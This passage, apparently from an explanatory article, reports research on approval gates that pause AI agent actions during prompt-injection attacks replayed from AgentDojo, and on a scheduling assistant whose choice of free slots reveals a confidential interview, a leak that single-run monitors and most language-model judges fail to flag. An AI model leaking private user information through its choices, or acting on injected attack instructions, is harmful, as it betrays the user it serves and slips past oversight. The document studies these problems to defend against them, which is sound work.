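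Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The table shows how many of those actions each rule would have paused for approval, and how often it would have paused actions during 1,209 harmless runs.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval points in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Simple read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
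| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware gate, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session-aware gate covered 11 more attack actions with only nine more approval points. All 11 came from AgentDojo's chat tasks, and the gain depends entirely on treating a web visit as a possible leak. That treatment is reasonable because links can leak data, but the replay therefore doesn't show a general advantage from remembering the session. The gate would also have asked for approval about as often as the read/write rule, roughly 1.6 times per harmless run.

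Waghmare and Sufi counted the points where the gate would have paused and assumed that the run would otherwise have continued unchanged. They didn't rerun any agent live, so the results don't show whether a person would have refused the attack actions, what the agent would have tried next, or whether honest tasks would still have succeeded.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Some leaks can't be found even in a complete record of one run. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, an assistant is allowed to tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The same times are free whether the user has an ordinary meeting or a confidential job interview, but the assistant offers 10 o'clock for the meeting and 11 for the interview. Anyone who knows this pattern can infer the interview from an offer of 11.

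Pandey and colleagues consider a rule that two runs with the same permitted information must disclose the same thing. They prove that a monitor watching one run at a time can't detect violations without false alarms. A single run can't differ from itself, so every run complies when judged alone, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run must let every run through. Schneider had already pointed out in 2000 that whether information leaks in one run depends partly on what would have happened in others.

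The researchers also asked nine language models to judge such runs step by step, with 30 trials per model. Eight models never objected, and the ninth objected in three trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the difference every time, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials.

This kind of leak may be uncommon in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in 80 scheduling trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent. Such leaks are also fairly easy to prevent when the designer knows what the task requires. If the software gives the model only the free and busy times, the reason for a meeting can't affect which slot the model offers.
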